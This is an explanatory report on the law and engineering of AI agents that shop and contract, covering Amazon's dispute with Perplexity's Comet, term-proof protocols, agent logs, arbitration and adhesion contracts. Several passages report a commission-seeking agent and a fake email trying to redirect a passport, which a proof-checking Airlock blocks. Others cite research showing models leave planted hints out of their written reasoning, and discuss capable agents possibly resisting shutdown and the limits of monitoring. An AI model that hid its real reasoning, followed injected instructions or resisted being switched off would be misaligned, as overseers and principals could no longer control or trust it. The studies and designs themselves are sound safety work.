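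Website terms had serious consequences for the data company hiQ. In 2022 it persuaded the Ninth Circuit that scraping public LinkedIn pages was not access "without authorization" under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But later that year, as Ropes & Gray recount, the trial court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and using fake profiles. The case ended in a $500,000 consent judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

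Amazon could also argue that Perplexity accepted the Conditions of Use by using the site. Ticketmaster made that argument successfully in *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), against a company whose software ticket brokers used to buy scarce seats in bulk. A federal court in Los Angeles found that RMG had probably agreed to Ticketmaster's terms by using the website, and it granted a preliminary injunction based partly on copyright law. The argument is harder to make about Comet because the Ninth Circuit found that the user is the one who enters. That finding concerns a different body of law, but Amazon would still need evidence that Perplexity used the store itself, for example to test the assistant.

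The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, asks whether the *Perplexity* reasoning means that Ticketmaster should have pursued only the brokers, or whether *RMG* means that Amazon should win on other grounds. As Goldman understands it, RMG kept helping after handing over the software, by relaying purchase requests through many internet addresses to avoid blocks. Perplexity also stays involved, because its assistant needs the company's servers to work. Courts may end up asking how much a provider does for each purchase, which would make cases expensive to fight and hard to predict.

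**Inducing breach of contract** is the most natural fit because the provider need not have signed anything. In California, Amazon would have to prove that it had a valid contract with the shopper, that Perplexity knew of the contract and intended to cause a breach, that the shopper breached it, and that Amazon suffered damage. Knowing that a breach is substantially certain to follow counts as intent. After the August meetings and the October letter, Perplexity could hardly deny knowing what Amazon's terms required.

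Perplexity would probably answer that it sells a general-purpose browser and that users decide where to shop. That is a reasonable defense against a claim that it induced people to use robots, but it is weaker against the claim about identification because Perplexity chose how Comet identifies itself. Damage is harder for Amazon to prove. The claim also depends on whether the shopper's contract is enforceable, including any agent clause that Amazon added after the shopper signed up.

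**Trespass to computers.** In its complaint, Amazon called Comet's visits a trespass that "involves code rather than a lockpick" (Insurance Journal, 2025). The relevant tort is *trespass to chattels*, or interference with movable property. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's highest court required damage to the computer system or its functioning, and held that unwanted emails distracting Intel's staff were not enough. The staff time that met the $5,000 test would therefore not meet this one. An assistant that looks at a few pages puts about as much load on a server as a person does, so Amazon would have a stronger claim with evidence that agents in large numbers slow or disrupt its systems.

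A site can use technical means to block an agent without proving a contract or going to court. Amazon began blocking Muse on the evening of 20 September, after Meta had declined to remove Amazon from the product. But a site has to recognise an agent before it can block it, and a mistake may turn away a human customer. Some blocks also depend on the bot operator's cooperation. In August 2025 Amazon updated its robots.txt file, which lists the parts of a site that bots should avoid, to exclude bots run by OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. PPC Land notes that these instructions are only advisory.

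Blocking also helps with the legal claims. If a provider updates its software the day after a site blocks it, the update is useful evidence of inducement because it shows that the provider knew it was unwelcome. Amazon is therefore in a stronger position if it combines blocking with an inducement claim than if it relies on either alone.

### A site owner's control and a user's freedom to delegate

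Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison fits Perplexity's 2024 scheme, in which Perplexity ordered from its own accounts, better than it fits Comet, whose user already has an account and could place the same order by hand. Perplexity compares using an agent to hiring an assistant. According to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*, Perplexity's position is that an agent inherits its user's permissions.

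But a human assistant does not usually send pictures of the employer's account to another company's servers. One flaw in Comet could also expose many accounts at once, and Kaba cited security researchers who had found ways to hijack it and steal data. According to the letter, Perplexity's terms gave the company broad rights to collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for their security. These are good reasons for a site to want to know when an agent is present.

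They are weaker reasons for excluding every agent, and Amazon has commercial reasons too. Its advertising brought in $68 billion last year, according to TechSpot, and an agent that goes straight to a product may skip the sponsored ones. Amazon has its own shopping chatbot, Rufus, and has tested a feature that buys from other companies' websites. App stores raise the same concern, that an operator sets the rules for its rivals.

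The Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) describes a brief, filed with the American Civil Liberties Union, which warned that Amazon's reading of the computer-crime laws would chill journalism and research. Goldman worries that contractual bans could have a similar effect, since people would have to check that they had permission before visiting each site. But Goldman also accepts that site operators need a power to exclude to stop hostile attacks, and expects them to claim more power than they need.

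Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, treat the dispute as a question of who should control how someone uses an account they already have. They define a delegation right as an account holder's authority to have an automated proxy use the account's existing privileges. The user can revoke this right, and the proxy, acting as the user's representative, can do nothing that the user could not do. In their economic model, a user, an agent provider and a platform each invest before they bargain over the gains. The user might set up a workflow, the provider might adapt its agent to the site, and the platform might improve its fraud checks.

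The parties divide the gains by the *Shapley value*, which pays each party the average of what it adds across every order in which the three could join. Suppose delegated shopping is worth $9 if the user, provider and platform all cooperate, and nothing if any one of them refuses. Each then gets $3. If the user has a protected right to delegate, and the user and provider can produce $6 without the platform, they get $4 each and the platform gets $1.

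The split affects what people build. Suppose the provider could spend 40 cents on a feature that adds $1 to the value of delegated shopping. It would get back about 33 cents if the platform had a veto and 50 cents if the user had the right, so it would build the feature only if the user had the right. Economists call this a *hold-up* problem, in which people invest too little because someone else can demand a share of the return afterwards.

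Zhang and Xu find that platform control discourages investment in this way. User control reduces the problem, but providers then spend too little on safety, because some of the harm from a careless agent falls on the platform and on other people. Under their third option, *certified delegation*, an agent that meets verifiable standards, such as explicit authorisation, audit records and limits on data collection, gets protected access, and the platform may refuse any other agent. In their simulations, this arrangement can waste less value than either of the others. The simulations use chosen parameters to illustrate the model and don't estimate what would happen at Amazon. The best arrangement in the model also varies with the setting, and platform control does better where privacy or harm to third parties matters most.

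Neither Amazon's nor Perplexity's conduct fits certified delegation well. Zhang and Xu exclude agents that bypass security systems, as Amazon alleges Comet did in August 2025. But under certified delegation, Amazon could not turn away a certified agent merely because it was automated, even though Amazon says every business should be able to choose whether to take part. Under the present rules, Perplexity might resist identifying Comet because Amazon could then block it. Amazon could offer certified access in its own terms, but providers would have little reason to rely on the offer if Amazon could withdraw it at any time.

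## How are agents' bargains proved and enforced?

Proving what two agents agreed is getting easier, but enforcing the agreement still depends on finding a person or company that can pay. Some technical systems avoid that problem by blocking forbidden actions, but they work only for duties that the parties can define exactly, such as a spending limit.

### Proving which terms applied

Suppose the buyer of the 100 unwanted mugs wants to send them back, but a week after the order the shop cut its returns period from 30 days to 14. The buyer has to show what the policy was on the day of the order. The Legal Context Protocol, a free technical standard launched on 24 June 2026, creates a record of the terms for such disputes. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*, agents already had ways to pay and to show who was acting, but no reliable record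 of the terms. The association maintains the standard with the company Integra Ledger, and the founding contributors include Google, IBM and the retailer Wayfair.

The Legal Context Protocol's documentation describes a purchase through x402, a payment standard for software. With the later check added, the steps are:

1. The shop puts a small file at a fixed address, the same on every website, so that any agent knows where to look. Under Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard*, the file needs only one entry, a link to the shop's terms. The terms must be a separate document that the agent can download.
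2. When the agent tries to buy something, the shop replies with a request for payment that includes a fingerprint of the terms.
3. The agent downloads the terms, computes the fingerprint itself and compares the two.
4. If they match, the agent saves the document and pays. The payment confirmation carries the same fingerprint.
5. In a later dispute, either side can recompute the fingerprint from its saved copy and compare it with the payment record.

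The fingerprint is a *hash*, a string of 64 characters that a standard formula computes from the file. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different string. The buyer's copy of the 30-day policy would produce the string on the payment record, and the shop's new 14-day version would not.

Nobody can reconstruct a document from its fingerprint, so the fingerprint is useless if neither side kept the file. Fingerprints are also optional. A shop that publishes only a link complies with the standard, even though it could replace the linked document at any time. Legal Context Protocol's *Level 2* requires a shop that does publish a fingerprint to serve a byte-for-byte identical file every time, so the shop cannot adjust the wording for each visitor.

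The more important limit is legal. The American Arbitration Association states that the protocol "does not make an agreement enforceable" and only proves what the agreement was. The association's *The Missing Layer in AI-Driven Commerce* lists four questions that agents' transactions raise: who is ultimately behind an action, on whose behalf they are acting, what the parties agreed, and what authority the agent had. A fingerprint helps show what the parties agreed. The mug dispute is mainly about the agent's authority, so the buyer would need other evidence too.

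In the Legal Context Protocol's documentation, *Examples* treats an agent that finds the terms and proceeds as having consented to them, citing section 14 of UETA. But that section does not settle which terms apply, so a court could still find that the buyer never accepted a particular clause. A draft standard posted by the IETF, an internet standards body, would collect a fuller set of evidence for disputes between agents' principals, but it leaves the legal effect of that evidence to local law and the facts of each case.

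### What an agent did, and why

Two companies can agree on which document governs their deal and still disagree about what it means. Lawyers would normally question the people who negotiated it, but if agents negotiated it, the lawyers will want the agents' logs.

Hoffman divides these logs into two kinds of record. A *provenance record* covers what an agent did: its prompt, its authority, the tools it used and the commitments it made, with times and signatures. A *fidelity record* would be a trustworthy account of why the agent did it. Hoffman thinks the industry has nearly solved the problem of provenance, but doubts that fidelity records exist for most of today's models.

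Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text does not always reveal what shaped the answer. Hoffman cites 2025 research by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, in which researchers planted hints that demonstrably changed a model's answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time. That model is now old, and newer ones may do better. Hoffman sees no guarantee of steady progress, because incentives can also lead a model to leave its real reasoning out of the text it shows.

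Contract disputes often depend on a party's reasons. A judge may need to know whether a party acted honestly, or whether it knew that the other side had made a mistake. A court might wrongly treat an agent's written reasoning as a confession when it is closer to a plausible story about why the agent acted.

Hoffman has drafted a clause that would keep most of this material out of a dispute. It makes the order conclusive evidence of the terms. Neither side may use prompts, logs or reasoning to interpret the contract, and both give up any claim based on an explanation of why an agent agreed to something. The clause makes exceptions for fraud, checking that the order is genuine, disputes about an agent's authority, defences that the parties cannot waive, and court orders.

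Under the authority exception, the mug buyer could still produce the prompt that asked for one mug. But if the shop's agent had noted that the order was probably an error and accepted it anyway, the shop would argue that the buyer, by accepting the clause, had given up any claim based on the note. The buyer might then have to prove fraud. Two large companies with similar agents have better reasons to accept the clause, since both would save the cost of arguing over text that may explain nothing.

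### Filling in missing terms

When a contract does not cover the disputed point, courts may supply a term, often by asking what the parties would have agreed. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) tested how well a missing term can be predicted from the rest of the contract. They hid a term that the parties to a real contract had negotiated, described an event that would trigger it, and asked ordinary people, practising lawyers and language models to predict the term. Ordinary people were right about half the time, which is twice the rate expected by chance. Lawyers were right 59% of the time and language models 88%.

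About two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how such deals work, and the rest from the wording of the particular contract. The models were nearly perfect on commercially normal terms but right about 60% of the time on unusual ones, where they still did better than any group of people.

Arbel and Hoffman propose that courts treat a model's prediction as evidence that the other side can challenge. Whoever offers the prediction would have to disclose the model, its version, the prompt, the settings and any tools it could use, so the opponent could run a competing test. Parties could also settle these matters in advance with a "Choice of Model" clause. Naming several models in the clause adds less protection than it seems to, because the models tend to make the same errors. In a test on 119 contracts, a panel of models that required a strict majority gave no answer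 for eight.

A hidden term differs from a missing one, however, because the parties wrote the hidden term and there was a right answer to recover. A real gap may exist because the parties could not agree, in which case they had no shared intention to predict. Arbel and Hoffman accept that deliberate disagreement is different. They also expect a new kind of silence once Choice of Model clauses are common. A company might run the draft through the chosen model, dislike what it predicts, and sign without raising the point because it could lose the deal by doing so. A court would then have to decide whether that company had consented.

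Contracts written by agents pose a harder problem for Arbel and Hoffman's method of using a model to predict a missing term. They argue that the method works because human bargaining leaves traces throughout a document. If agents wrote the contract, a model might predict the term just as well, but its prediction would no longer show what any person intended. A court could still use the prediction to learn what such deals normally contain. That may be a sensible default, but the court would be applying a market standard and should say so.

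They suggest that the principals' instructions might become the best evidence of intention, but do not claim to have solved the problem. Hoffman's draft clause would stop a court from using prompts to interpret the contract. Companies that adopt it would therefore give up what may be the only record of what a person wanted.

### Making somebody pay

An AI agent cannot be liable for a breach, so the person or company that is liable has to be identifiable. That person or company also has to be able to pay if the victim wants compensation.

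Suspension from a marketplace is usually the quickest penalty. The operator closes the account and the principal loses future business, much as traders have long shut out merchants with bad reputations. This is a serious threat to a seller with years of good reviews, but it does little to deter someone who can open a new account the same day and run a copy of the same agent. The operator therefore has to check who is behind each account.

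Unlike suspension, *escrow* can compensate the victim. A third party holds the payment until the seller has delivered, or holds a deposit in case the seller fails to. The victim does not have to track down the seller, but can recover only the money held in escrow. If a $500 agent service deletes a customer's sales records, a $500 refund will cover little of the loss. Somebody also has to decide whether the seller delivered.

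Legal Context Protocol's *Level 4* lists several options, including escrow and arbitration, but prescribes none. For large numbers of small deals, it suggests using software to compare what the seller promised with what it delivered, because a later dispute would cost more than it was worth.

*Arbitration* is a private hearing before a decision-maker whom the parties have agreed to use. The arbitrator's decision, called an award, binds them, and courts can set it aside only on narrow grounds. Arbel and Hoffman mention a claimant against the games company Valve who challenged an award, alleging that the arbitrator had ChatGPT write parts of it. A federal court dismissed the challenge in December 2025 on jurisdictional grounds, without deciding whether such use of AI would justify setting an award aside.

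An arbitrator cannot seize a bank account, so if the loser refuses to pay, the winner has to ask a court to enforce the award. Under the *New York Convention* of 1958, courts in more than 170 countries must generally enforce awards made in other member countries without hearing the case again. No treaty on court judgments has nearly as many members. A buyer in Texas who wins an award against a seller in Singapore can take the award and the arbitration agreement to a Singapore court, which can help the buyer collect from the seller's assets there.

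Courts can refuse to enforce an arbitration award on a few grounds, and two of them could cause trouble with agents. One is that the arbitration agreement was invalid, so a principal could argue that its agent had no authority to accept it. The other is that the loser did not get proper notice of the case. A claimant who knows only the other party's account name or cryptocurrency address may not know whom to notify.

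The Convention also requires a written agreement, which it describes as a signed document or an exchange of letters or telegrams. In 2006 UNCITRAL recommended that courts treat this list as non-exhaustive, which helps with contracts that agents make electronically.

Even if an award goes unchallenged, the winner can collect only what the loser is able to pay. A trader could run its agents through a company with no assets and abandon the company after a large award against it. The same problem affects court judgments, although courts can sometimes freeze assets early or make owners who have abused a company pay its debts. A marketplace can reduce the risk by verifying principals when they join and requiring deposits or insurance from them.

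A more basic problem with small claims is that a lawyer could easily cost the mug buyer more than the $1,200 at stake. Terms that bar class actions stop buyers from sharing that cost.

### Stopping a breach before it happens

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a system that does not rely on penalties. In its example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights in hotels and obtain a visa. The agent may commit at most €2,000, may send the passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The family puts another €300 in escrow for the agency.

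The agent runs inside a program called the Airlock, which holds the passport and the escrow and controls every tool the agent can use. The agent chooses its own actions, but it must attach a proof to each one, written in Lean, a language for writing mathematics in a form that a computer can check. The Airlock works out what the agent must prove, checks the proof, and carries out the action only if the proof is correct. Otherwise it returns an error, and the agent can try something else.

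To state this more exactly, let C(s) mean that a situation s complies with the contract. Let D(s, s′) mean that the action, if it starts in situation s, could lead to situation s′ at some point while it runs. For every compliant situation s that fits what the agent can see, the agent has to prove that

C(s′) holds for every s′ such that D(s, s′).

It must also prove that D allows at least one outcome. Otherwise an action that D did not cover would pass automatically, because there would be no outcomes to check. Suppose the agent has already committed €900 and wants a room that will cost at most €400 including fees. In every outcome the total is at most €1,300, so the proof is simple arithmetic. If the room could cost €1,200, the total could reach €2,100 and no valid proof would exist.

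Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate the system with an untrustworthy agent. It tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the Airlock blocks the booking because the hotel has no rating. The agent asks for a rating and gets a 5. When it asks again, the Airlock returns the recorded 5. Later, a fake email tells the agent to send the passport to a different address, but the agent cannot prove that this is allowed. Once the agent has booked all three nights and obtained the visa, it proves that the job is complete, and the Airlock releases the €300 whether or not the family approves. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the money back.

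Their main theorem guarantees that the contract's conditions hold at every moment from its start until it closes, whatever the agent tries. It rests on four assumptions:

- The proof checker accepts only valid proofs.
- D includes everything that an action can really lead to.
- The contract starts in a compliant situation, and the Airlock's own routine operations keep it compliant.
- The Airlock runs as designed.

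None of these requires a well-behaved agent, but the agent must be able to act only through the Airlock. Otherwise, D would have to cover whatever the agent might do outside it.

The theorem is about the Airlock's records, and applying it to the real world requires two further assumptions. First, the records must be accurate. If a hotel adds a fee that the booking service never reported, the family can pay more than €2,000 while the records show less. Second, the conditions must capture what the family wanted. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates.

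The paper's theorems were checked in Lean, but it reports no trial with agents doing real work. An agent that never finds a valid proof breaks no rules, but it also doesn't complete its task. The paper leaves open how often agents would find proofs in time, what resources this would take, and whether people could write contracts that match their intentions.

Ye and Tan (2026) propose a simpler mechanism in *Agent Contracts*, and they did test it. Their "contract" is a set of limits that a company can place on its own agents, such as limits on time, tools and computing costs. They cite a case in which two agents spent eleven days asking each other for clarification and ran up a $47,000 bill. After each step, a monitor adds up what the agent has used and stops the agent if it has passed a limit.

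In one experiment, agents wrote code for 70 programming problems with and without limits. With limits, they used 90% fewer tokens (the pieces of text that models process) and solved 52.9% of the problems, against 60.0% without. The difference in solve rate was not statistically significant, but a test of this size could easily miss a real loss of quality. In another experiment, an agent without limits got stuck evaluating its own work and never submitted anything, while the limited version finished.

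The monitor can still act too late. In 50 research tasks shared by three agents, the budgets handed out never added up to more than the total. But one agent used 56,000 tokens against a limit of 40,000 before the monitor stopped it, because the system can count a model call's tokens only after the call ends. A hotel booking is easier to control because the agent can know the maximum price before it commits.

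### Spending limits and reasonable care

A computer can check a spending limit because the parties can reduce it to a number. Whether an agent took reasonable care depends on what a sensible person would have done in the circumstances, which a court usually decides afterwards. Suppose an AI travel agent stays within budget and uses only approved airlines, but books a 35-minute connection at a large airport for a family with two small children. The contract could set a minimum connection time, but someone would have to anticipate that problem and every other way a trip could be badly planned.

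Ciliberto and colleagues let the parties appoint an expert for questions that can't be settled by a formula. The expert might be an AI model with a fixed prompt, like the one that rated the hotels, and the contract treats its verdict as true. If the model also assessed the connection, its verdict on reasonable care would bind the parties even if a court would disagree. A hotel or airline could also write its descriptions to get a better verdict. Testing the expert on difficult cases and limiting repeat requests would help, but a bad verdict would still lead to a bad booking even if the proof was correct.

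OpenAI's requirement that users exercise oversight "appropriate to the task" is a duty of the same kind. No Airlock could enforce it unless someone judged what oversight was appropriate. Enforcing such duties will continue to depend on arbitrators and courts, and therefore on records and on principals who can pay.

### Can the usual controls keep up with agents?

Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that incentives, monitoring and penalties, the usual ways principals control human agents, will work on software. A commission gives a salesperson a reason to sell more, but money does not necessarily motivate an AI agent. Designing the agent to pursue its own wealth would give it a reason to cheat its principal. Many failures are also matters of competence, and offering a bonus will not teach an agent to tell one mug from 100.

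Financial penalties are unlikely to deter an agent that doesn't care about money, but contracts can impose them on people and companies that do. But the party that pays may not be able to fix the problem. A provider can improve its agent, while a user can do little more than write clearer instructions or stop using it. Terms that make users responsible for their agents' purchases therefore weaken the provider's incentive to improve the agent.

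Kolt's doubts about monitoring are harder to answer. Watching agents that work at superhuman speed is expensive, and people may be unable to judge a system built to outperform them. Other AI agents could do the monitoring, but they may have the same flaws. Monitoring also only identifies problems, and something else has to prevent or penalise them. Provenance records make it easier to find out what happened, though usually after the money has gone. The Airlock does better because it checks every action in advance and does not need to understand the agent's reasoning.

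Kolt argues that switching off an agent can hurt a business that depends on it, and that a capable agent might resist. An agent confined to the Airlock cannot act without permission, so resistance is less of a worry as long as the confinement holds, but the business still loses the agent's work when it is switched off.

Hoffman's purchasing agent spent a weekend accepting a clause that made its company cover suppliers' losses. An Airlock could have kept the agent within a spending limit without anyone watching. To block the clause, the company would have had to think of forbidding it beforehand and have a reliable way to recognise such clauses in each supplier's wording. Recognising them takes legal judgement, which the Airlock would have to get from an expert.

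## Are take-it-or-leave-it terms enforceable?

American courts enforce most take-it-or-leave-it terms that a customer had a fair chance to see, whether or not the customer read them. The law is less settled when only an AI agent saw the terms.

Suppose a household tells its agent to reorder a water filter. The usual model is out of stock, so the agent pays $30 for an equivalent from another shop. That shop's terms turn the purchase into a monthly subscription and require all disputes to go to arbitration. The agent has authority to buy a filter, but nobody in the household has seen the shop's website. The US law firm FBT Gibbons gives a similar example in *Contracting by Agent*.

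### Notice and assent without a reader

Under a *clickwrap* agreement, the customer must tick a box or press a button to accept the terms. Under a *browsewrap* agreement, the site posts a link to its terms, often at the foot of the page, and treats any use of the site as acceptance. US courts usually enforce clickwrap, but they usually reject browsewrap unless the customer knew about the terms or the site made them hard to miss.

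Many shops use something in between, such as a line beside the order button saying that anyone who orders accepts the linked terms. In *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), the Ninth Circuit required reasonably conspicuous notice and an action that clearly shows assent. The website's notice failed that test, partly because it was in tiny grey type.

A shopping agent that reads a page's code can read terms set in tiny grey type. If a court treated the software like a human agent, it might count whatever the agent read as known to the household, and the shop could enforce terms that no person would have noticed. If the court treated the software as only a tool, it could ask whether a person looking at the same page would have noticed the terms. That seems the better test, because it does not reward shops for hiding terms from people.

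The closest precedent is *Register.com v. Verio* (2004). Verio, a web services company, used a program to query Register.com's database of domain names every day, and each reply came with terms restricting use of the data. A federal appeals court held Verio to the terms because Verio knew about them and kept querying the database. The household's case differs because people at Verio knew the terms, while the household has never heard of the filter shop.

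Agents may also change which kind of agreement gives better evidence of assent. A person's click suggests that the person at least saw the box, while an agent's click shows only that the agent got past the page. A record that the agent downloaded the terms and compared them with its instructions would be better evidence, even if the site had no box to tick.

FBT Gibbons lists several events that might count as assent, including the original instruction, a standing setting, the agent's click and the payment. It advises companies to choose one, design the purchase around it, and save the exact terms in force at that moment. Approving a payment in ChatGPT Wallet would be good evidence that the household accepted the price but weaker evidence that it accepted the subscription, since the approval covers the items, the total and the card.

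The UK law firm Cripps argues in *Artificial acceptance* (2026) that a seller who took reasonable steps to disclose its terms can hold the user to them, because sellers cannot tell whether a customer is using AI. That reasoning is weaker when an agent identifies itself, as Amazon wants agents to do. A seller that knows it is dealing with an agent could email the subscription terms to the household before the first renewal.

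### The two halves of unconscionability

Even if the terms are part of the contract, the household can argue that they are unconscionable. *Procedural* unconscionability concerns how the contract was made, such as whether one side had any choice or the other side hid a term. *Substantive* unconscionability concerns how one-sided the term itself is. Courts generally require some of both. In California, courts require less evidence of an unfair procedure when the term is very harsh.

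These arguments rarely succeed against online terms. Boyack finds in *Modern Consumer Contracting and Online Terms* that most courts presume a company's standard terms are the contract, and enforce them unless they are shockingly unfair. One reason is that the customer had an opportunity to read the terms and went ahead anyway. FBT Gibbons thinks this reason is much weaker when the customer never visited the page, but adds that an agent's acceptance does not make the terms more one-sided.

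The shop would answer that the household chose to send an agent and could have asked it for a summary. Cripps also suggests that hardly anyone reads terms when shopping online, so an agent that skips them may make little difference. That is a good answer for a clause on page nine, but it is less convincing for the subscription, because a human shopper might well have seen the word "monthly" beside the price.

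The agent's involvement therefore helps the household's case on procedure, but the outcome will probably depend on the substance of the terms. A court would likely enforce a subscription that the household can cancel with one click, but it could well refuse to enforce a three-year commitment with a $500 cancellation fee, even if a person rather than an agent had clicked.

The household may have a better argument under the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, a mandatory federal rule on subscriptions. It requires online sellers to disclose the terms clearly and get the customer's "express informed consent" before charging. It is doubtful that an agent's click meets that standard when the household only asked for one filter.

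### Arbitration clauses and class-action waivers

Arbitration clauses often include a *class-action waiver*, which stops customers from combining their claims. The waiver matters a great deal for agents because one faulty update can cause many customers the same small loss. If an agent wrongly signed up 50,000 households and each lost $30, the total would be $1.5 million, but no lawyer would take a $30 case.

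The Supreme Court upheld a class-action waiver in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a dispute over $30.22 in sales tax on phones that AT&T had advertised as free. California courts had treated most such waivers in take-it-or-leave-it consumer contracts as unconscionable, but the Court held that the Federal Arbitration Act overrides that rule.

Courts enforce these terms against businesses too. In *American Express v. Italian Colors* (2013), the Supreme Court enforced a class-arbitration waiver against merchants who wanted to bring an antitrust claim over card fees. It did so even though the expert evidence would have cost at least several hundred thousand dollars and the most any one merchant could recover was under $39,000.

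Some disputes will still reach a judge. US courts normally decide for themselves whether the parties formed an arbitration agreement, so a household could argue in court that its agent had no authority to accept one. Conflicting contracts can also bring a dispute before a judge. In *Coinbase v. Suski* (2024), one contract sent disputes to arbitration and a later one sent them to the California courts. The Supreme Court held that a court must decide which contract governs. If a buyer accepted one set of terms at sign-up and their agent accepted a conflicting set at checkout, the buyer could make a similar argument.

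Lawyers have also learned to file thousands of individual arbitration claims at once, which can cost the company a lot in fees. Ticketmaster responded by adopting special rules for mass claims. In *Heckman v. Live Nation* (2024), the Ninth Circuit found those rules unconscionable, partly because Ticketmaster could change its terms without notice and apply the changes to existing claims. AI should make mass claims cheaper to prepare, so more companies will probably rewrite their arbitration clauses.

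### Why businesses get less protection

US courts tend to assume that a business understands its contracts and can walk away from a bad one. FBT Gibbons argues that this assumption poorly describes a small merchant that has built its systems around Amazon's seller interface, or a developer that depends on Apple's App Store.

European hotels are in a similar position. The Hospitality Tribune's *HOTREC study finds Booking Holdings and Expedia Group capture 85%* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,713 hotels by their trade body, HOTREC. The two companies took more than 85% of hotels' bookings through online travel agencies. HOTREC wants stricter regulation, and the figure excludes direct bookings. Still, a hotel that rejects both companies' terms gives up most customers who book through such agencies.

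Platforms have a reasonable case for standard terms, since Amazon could not negotiate separately with every seller. They also argue that they are entitled to decide how others use their property and products. FBT Gibbons calls these contracts private regulation, because the platform writes the rules, changes them when it likes and can exclude anyone who breaks them. That description fits best when a merchant has no practical alternative to the platform.

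For a business that sells agents or uses them to trade, the termination clause may matter most. According to FBT Gibbons, Amazon's terms for its seller interface and Apple's developer terms generally let the platform suspend access immediately, for broadly defined causes and with little chance to fix the problem. OpenAI has a similar power over GPTs. A company whose only product is an agent in one catalogue could lose its income within hours.

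Platforms can do the same damage by changing their terms. Some apply changes as soon as they post them. Others give 14 or 30 days' notice of "material" changes, but define "material" themselves. In 2023, Twitter and Reddit changed the terms or prices of access to their data, which disrupted businesses built on it. In 2025, Meta changed its WhatsApp Business terms to restrict AI providers' access.

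Customers in the US have some protection against contract changes they never heard about. In a 2007 case against the phone company Talk America, the Ninth Circuit held that the company could not bind a customer just by posting new terms on its website, because customers have no duty to keep checking. But an AI agent could easily check every morning, so a court might be less sympathetic to a business that had one and did not use it to check for new terms.

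Audit clauses usually let the platform inspect the merchant but not the other way round. Platforms need some of this power to catch fraud, but a platform that sells its own shopping agent could also use an audit to learn how a competitor's agent works. FBT Gibbons recommends limiting what the platform may inspect and barring it from using the findings to compete.

Rules on identification and automation, like those Amazon invoked against Perplexity, determine which agents can trade. Some agreements ban automation without the platform's written approval. Such a rule can keep out abusive bots, but it also lets the platform approve its partners' agents and reject those of the partners' rivals.

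These clauses give the platform more power in combination. If it can terminate a merchant for breaking any published policy and can also rewrite its policies, it could expel a merchant in March for using a pricing agent it allowed in January, even if the agent's behavior hasn't changed. The same contracts often include indemnities and liability caps, which leave the merchant with most of the resulting loss.

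A merchant in the US can argue that the platform used its discretion in bad faith, or rely on state laws against unfair business practices. FBT Gibbons expects the state laws to be most useful against terms that stop merchants from giving customers truthful information, as in Epic Games' dispute with Apple. These laws are less useful to a merchant who simply got a bad deal.

### European rules for consumers and merchants

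European consumers are better protected. Under the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance in the parties' rights to the consumer's detriment. The term does not have to be shocking. The Directive's examples of terms that may be unfair include ones that consumers had no real chance to learn about before agreeing, ones that let the seller change the contract without a valid reason stated in it, and some compulsory arbitration clauses.

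A European household would therefore have a good chance of avoiding the filter shop's arbitration clause. It could not use the Directive to challenge the $30 price as too high, because the fairness test does not cover a price stated in plain language. The shop would argue that its link gave the household a real opportunity to read the terms. The Directive was written for people who shop for themselves, and it leaves open whether giving that opportunity to their agent is enough.

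Small merchants rely on the Platform-to-Business (P2B) Regulation, which has applied since July 2020, because the Directive does not protect businesses. A platform must give them at least 15 days' notice before it changes its terms, and longer if they need time to adapt. They may leave during that period, and a change made without the required notice is void. A platform must give reasons when it suspends a merchant, and must normally give reasons and 30 days' notice when it ends the whole relationship.

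These are mostly rights to a warning and an explanation. A platform can still impose a harsh new term once the 15-day notice period ends. The Regulation also covers only services through which businesses offer goods or services to consumers. A catalogue that sells agents to European consumers could be covered, but the parts of AWS Marketplace where companies sell to other companies probably are not.

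Regulators have recently begun to enforce the Regulation. BDK Advokati's *P2B Regulation has teeth* describes a French order that required Booking.com to bring its terms into compliance or face penalties of up to €69.35 million. The company made 44 amendments, which took effect in January 2026. Italy's regulator acted against Refurbed, a much smaller marketplace, over matters such as its complaint system and how it explained its rankings.

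But the Regulation may not survive in its present form. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to repeal it as part of the Digital Omnibus. The rules on suspension and termination would have stayed until the end of 2032, while the 15-day notice rule would have ended immediately. The Commission argued that two newer laws, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, cover much of the same ground. It also noted that businesses had made few formal complaints.

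Austria, Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands disagreed. Their *Non-paper on the repeal of the P2B Regulation in the Digital omnibus* reported a growing number of complaints and warned that the newer laws would leave gaps. The Digital Markets Act, for instance, applies only to the largest platforms. The Act also borrows definitions from the P2B Regulation (Göhsl, 2026, *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*), so a full repeal would require amending the Act too.

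The member states' negotiators moved towards the four governments' position. A May draft (Council of the EU, 2026) would keep the rules on notice, termination, ranking and complaints and delete others. A June note, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), kept that compromise and added a review every three years. The Council agreed its position on the whole package on 21 October. According to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), the European Parliament should settle its own position in February 2027 and will then negotiate with the Council. The P2B Regulation remains in force until those negotiations finish.

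### Will agents end adhesion?

Almost nobody reads standard terms. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked visits to software companies' websites and found that only one or two shoppers in every thousand opened the licence agreement. A seller can therefore add a harsh term without losing customers.

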